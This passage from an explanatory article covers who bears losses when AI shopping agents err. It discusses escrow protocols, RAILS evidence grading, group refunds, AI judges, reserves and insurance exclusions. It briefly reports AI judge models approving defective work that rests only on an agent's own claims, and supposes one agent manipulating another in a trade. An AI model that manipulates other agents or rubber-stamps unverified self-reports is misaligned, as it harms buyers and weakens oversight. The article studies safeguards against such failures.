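3. If the agent doesn't sign in time, the hotel releases the room.
4. The hotel's system confirms the booking before a deadline, and the software that connects it to the protocol signs a receipt.
5. The protocol's operator submits proof of the receipt. At a fee of 1.5%, the escrow pays the hotel $504.71 and keeps $7.69.
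6. If the hotel can't confirm, the operator returns the full $512.40. If the operator does nothing, the buyer can take the money back once the escrow expires.
7. If the buyer cancels after the hotel has been paid, the hotel's own rules determine the refund, and the operator sends it.

The deadlines must fall in a particular order:

deadline to confirm + safety margin < escrow expiry < end of the hotel's hold

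If the hotel holds the room until noon, the escrow might expire at 11.59 and the hotel's deadline to confirm might be 11.53. The safety margin, a little under five minutes in the planned version, gives the payment time to reach the blockchain. Without it, the hotel could confirm a room just as the buyer took the money back. If this still happens because the operator is too slow, the operator has to pay the hotel.

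This protects buyers well when a seller fails to deliver, but does little when the buyer's own agent made the mistake. If the agent books the wrong week, the hotel confirms the room and collects the money, and any refund depends on the hotel's cancellation terms. Buyers of shipped goods can challenge the receipt within a suggested limit of 24 hours, but a jacket may take five days to arrive. If people decided the challenges, a burst of challenges would form a queue, as card disputes do.

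With escrow, the seller pays a fee and waits for its money, and the buyer can't spend that money on anything else in the meantime. Mohammadkhani and colleagues have published a specification but have not yet measured how it performs in use.

*TessPay* (Goenka, Pathak and Asthana, 2026) proposes releasing money from escrow only when technical evidence, such as a verifiable copy of what a website sent, proves that the agent carried out its task. Such evidence could prove that the agent bought a jacket, but not that the jacket suited the trip.

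### Checking that the agent did what it was asked

de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan (2026), in *RAILS*, try to catch agents' own mistakes before payment becomes final. RAILS turns a request into a signed list of requirements, such as the dates and type of a hotel room, and compares it with evidence of what the agent did. The parties choose how strong the evidence must be. The weakest of six grades is the agent's own word. Higher grades include a receipt from an outside company and a log from tamper-resistant hardware. RAILS won't release money on evidence below the chosen grade, even if an AI judge finds it convincing.

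De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan compared RAILS with nine AI models acting as judges on 180 invented reports of completed work, such as software repairs. When the only evidence was the agent's own claim, the models approved between 0% and 96.7% of the defective work. The four models that approved none of it also rejected at least half of the sound work. Some reports were matched pairs that differed only in whether the work was sound, and no model approved the sound version more often than the defective one.

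They then estimated how much money would be at risk if Mistral Large, which approved 86.7% of the defective work, decided on its own which payments to release:

exposure = 10,000 payments × share that are defective × 86.7% × $200

The estimate assumes a loss of $200 per defect. Nobody knows how often agents' purchases are defective, so it uses a range of rates from 0.5% to 20%. With a lenient judge, the exposure is about $8,700 to $347,000 per 10,000 payments. RAILS brings it to zero, but the four strictest models would also have done so.

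RAILS reaches zero by refusing everything supported only by the agent's own claims, even when the work is sound. A looser setting accepts weaker evidence for small payments. In a separate simulation, this setting let through 40.7% of legitimate payments, and losses were about 940 times lower than with a permissive judge.

Combining the two results gives a rough estimate of how many valid payments RAILS would delay to prevent losses. At a defect rate of 0.5%, it would delay about 5,900 valid payments and prevent about $8,700 in losses, or $1.47 in losses prevented per valid payment delayed. At 20%, it would delay about 4,700 and prevent $347,000, or about $73 per payment. Checks this strict make sense for purchases that often go wrong or cost a lot when they do, but probably not for everyday shopping.

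RAILS also depends on the list of requirements being right. If the agent turns "a good jacket for my trip" into "a jacket in size L under $300", the ski jacket will pass. De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan, whose company is developing RAILS, acknowledge this limit.

### One decision for everyone affected

If a faulty update makes an agent place 200,000 duplicate orders, someone could establish the cause once and then refund every affected customer. US companies already do something similar when they reverse a duplicate payroll file.

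Paying every claim unread can be cheaper than reading them all, even if some are invalid. Suppose it costs $10 to read a claim and each refund is $60. Reading all 200,000 claims would cost $2 million. Paying them unread would waste $60 on each invalid claim, so it is cheaper as long as fewer than one claim in six is invalid. Customers would also get their money within days. To prevent false claims, the provider could take the list of customers from its own log instead of inviting claims.

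If the update made the agent choose unsuitable jackets instead, the provider can't tell from the log which customers are unhappy. It could offer to take back every jacket the faulty version bought, but it would then pay for many returns the fault didn't cause.

A group decision also treats people alike even when their losses differ. A customer whose duplicate order pushed her bank account into overdraft has lost more than $60, so she needs a way to have her own case heard. A mistake in the group decision would affect all 200,000 people.

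When an agent has bought from thousands of shops, it can be hard to find everyone affected. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan and colleagues, 2025) proposes an identifier for each running copy of an agent. Login tokens can't link an agent's actions across services, because each token works with only one. If the identifier also recorded the agent's version, a bank could find every payment made by a faulty version. But identifiers help only if many companies recognise them, and a leak of the records could show attackers which users are worth targeting.

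Chan and colleagues also propose rollback tools for agents' actions, with a standard way to request a reversal. For example, two people could agree that a trade between their agents is void if an independent monitor finds that one agent manipulated the other. Shops may resist because they can't predict demand if many orders might be undone, and somebody has to review the requests.

Easy reversal could also make developers and users careless, since whoever runs the reversal system would bear the cost of their mistakes. Chan and colleagues suggest charging users a premium or a share of each loss. A $20 charge per reversal would discourage carelessness, but it would also make reversal useless to someone with a genuine $15 loss.

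### Letting software decide the claims

The best argument for automated adjudication, in which software decides claims, is that its capacity can grow as fast as the claims do. The invented office of 110 people needs 194 days to clear the backlog from one bad day. A company could start more copies of an AI judge within minutes and shut them down the next day. If each decision cost five cents, the company could decide all 200,000 claims for $10,000. Software could also compare the claims and might notice that they share a cause, which is hard for someone who reads 54 a day. If customers use agents to file claims, an office staffed only by people may never catch up.

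The main weakness is that a judge built on the same model as the agent may make the same error. Suppose an agent misreads a compatibility table and orders the wrong printer cartridges for 200,000 people. A judge running on the same model may misread the table too and conclude that the cartridges fit. A judge whose errors were unrelated to the agent's might wrongly refuse 5% of the claims, or 10,000, while one that repeated the misreading half the time would refuse 100,000.

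Even then, the judge could be better than nothing. If the office's staff handled only appeals, they could decide 100,000 in about 17 days. But some customers would never appeal, especially if they asked their own agent and it also told them the cartridge fits.

A judge model from another company should help, but it won't remove the problem, because models from different companies also share many errors. Better evidence may matter more than the choice of judge. In de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan's experiments, all nine models caught every defect when a trustworthy log listed the failed tests. But the reports were invented, so the results can't show whether a model is too lenient towards an agent built on the same model.

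The judge can also create a new shared fault. Two of Google's models, tested in the same week, approved 43.3% and 96.7% of the defective work that relied on the agent's own claims. A company that switched from the first to the second could more than double its wrong approvals of such work, so it should release updates to its judge in stages too.

### Reserves and guarantees

If the assistant's provider set aside four cents from each purchase, it would have $14.6 million after a year, enough to refund $60 to each of the 200,000 customers immediately, without waiting for banks or shops to decide. The reserve would fall short if the bad day came in the first 300 days, or if two came in the same year.

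A guarantee, such as American Express's promise to cover errors by registered agents, also spares customers the wait, but its reliability depends on the guarantor's ability to pay many claims at once.

Mohammadkhani and colleagues try to limit such promises in advance by capping the refunds the operator might have to cover for each seller. Suppose a seller has used $90,000 of a $100,000 cap when 100 agents each request a $1,000 offer at the same moment. If the system checked each request only against completed sales, all 100 could pass and the total could reach $190,000. The protocol instead counts each offer against the cap as soon as it is issued, so only ten get through. Sellers bear the cost, because the operator can withhold part of their takings and they lose sales when genuine demand reaches the cap.

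### Why insurers struggle with losses that arrive together

Insurance works best when losses are independent. Suppose 10,000 companies each have a 1% chance per year of losing $1 million because of an agent's error. If the errors are unrelated, an insurer can expect about 100 losses a year and will rarely see more than 130. It could charge each company about $13,000 a year and cover the claims in nearly every year.

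Now suppose all 10,000 companies use the same model, and there is a 1% chance each year that a fault hits them all. The average cost is still $100 million a year, but a year when it happens would cost $10 billion. If keeping that much money available cost the insurer 5% a year, it would have to charge each company about $60,000 a year to cover an average loss of $10,000, and few companies would buy the policy at that price.

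The real market has some of this concentration. According to Trout and colleagues, three providers' models account for over 80% of deployments. In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) judge that this risk fails three of the usual insurability tests: the losses aren't independent, they have no clear maximum, and the premium is hard to make affordable. They compared 55 AI risks with 26 insurance products, standard policies and exclusions. None of the public products covered the combined loss when one provider's failure affects many policyholders, though a single policyholder might still have a valid claim.

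### What insurance covered in 2026

Some insurers sell cover specifically for AI. Leung and colleagues list policies from Armilla, with a limit of $25 million, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, with a limit of $50 million. Munich Re has insured guarantees of AI systems' performance since 2018. Where Leung and colleagues found a public position on a risk, the insurer claimed to cover it in 52.7% of cases, excluded it in 19.7% and was unclear in 27.5%. These figures come mostly from insurers' public statements, so the share of cases in which insurers would actually pay out is probably below 52.7%.

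Trout and colleagues report that in March 2026 more than 90% of insurers' exposure to agents' errors came from policies that neither clearly include nor exclude such errors. For example, ordinary cyber or property insurance may cover the loss if an AI logistics platform fails and disrupts a supply chain, according to Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage* (2026). *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (Rooprai and Saini, 2026) reports that cyber insurers including QBE and Beazley are reviewing their policy wording, and that the industry is debating whether an AI system that acts on its own counts as an attacker.

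Exclusions are spreading too. Verisk, which writes standard wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The definition quoted in Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* is broad enough to include a shopping agent built on a language model. One of these exclusions removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury such as libel, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). A customer who loses $60 on a mistaken order has usually suffered none of these, so this exclusion matters more when an agent orders the wrong part for a dangerous machine. The insurer W. R. Berkley has filed a broader exclusion. Leung and colleagues found that it would remove cover for 39 of their 55 risks.

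It isn't clear how many insurers will use these exclusions. Alana McMullin, an insurance lawyer, expected insurers to add them to most types of policy quickly, but said in July that nobody yet knew how broad the exclusions would be (Carrier Management, 2026). In October, the head of the insurance broker Marsh warned that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

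Trout and colleagues want insurers to offer clear cover for agents, but they advise excluding losses that can't yet be insured, such as those from a failure at an AI model's provider. A shop insured on those terms would be covered for its own agent's isolated mistakes but not for a fault in the underlying model that hit thousands of shops at once. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance and so has an interest in both the new cover and its limits.

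For the largest losses, they suggest a fund that AI developers pay into together, bonds whose investors lose money if a disaster happens, and government support paid for by taxpayers. These measures are meant for disasters costing billions, while a provider could cover a bad day of shopping errors from its own reserve.

### Who pays

| Measure | Who bears most of the cost | What they give up |
|---|---|---|
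| Spending caps and rate limits | Users | Some of the convenience of not approving purchases |
| Staged releases | Users | Quick access to improvements |
| Automatic pauses | Users and shops | Purchases and sales during false alarms |
| Escrow | Buyers and sellers | Use of the money until the seller has met the conditions, plus a fee |
| Strict checks before payment | Buyers and sellers | Speed, when a valid payment is held up |
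| One decision for a group | Whoever funds the refunds | Money paid on some invalid claims |
| Automated adjudication | People whose claims it wrongly refuses | A person's judgement, unless they appeal |
| Reserves and guarantees | The provider or guarantor, and sellers whose takings are withheld | Money they could use elsewhere |
| Insurance | Policyholders | Premiums, often without cover for shared faults |

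The agent's provider is usually best placed to prevent a shared fault, but it bears little of the cost under most of these measures. If users and shops absorb the losses, the provider has less reason to slow down its releases or pay for better checks. Requiring it to refund customers from its own reserve would give it more reason to do so, though customers would probably pay for the reserve through higher prices, and small providers might not be able to afford one.
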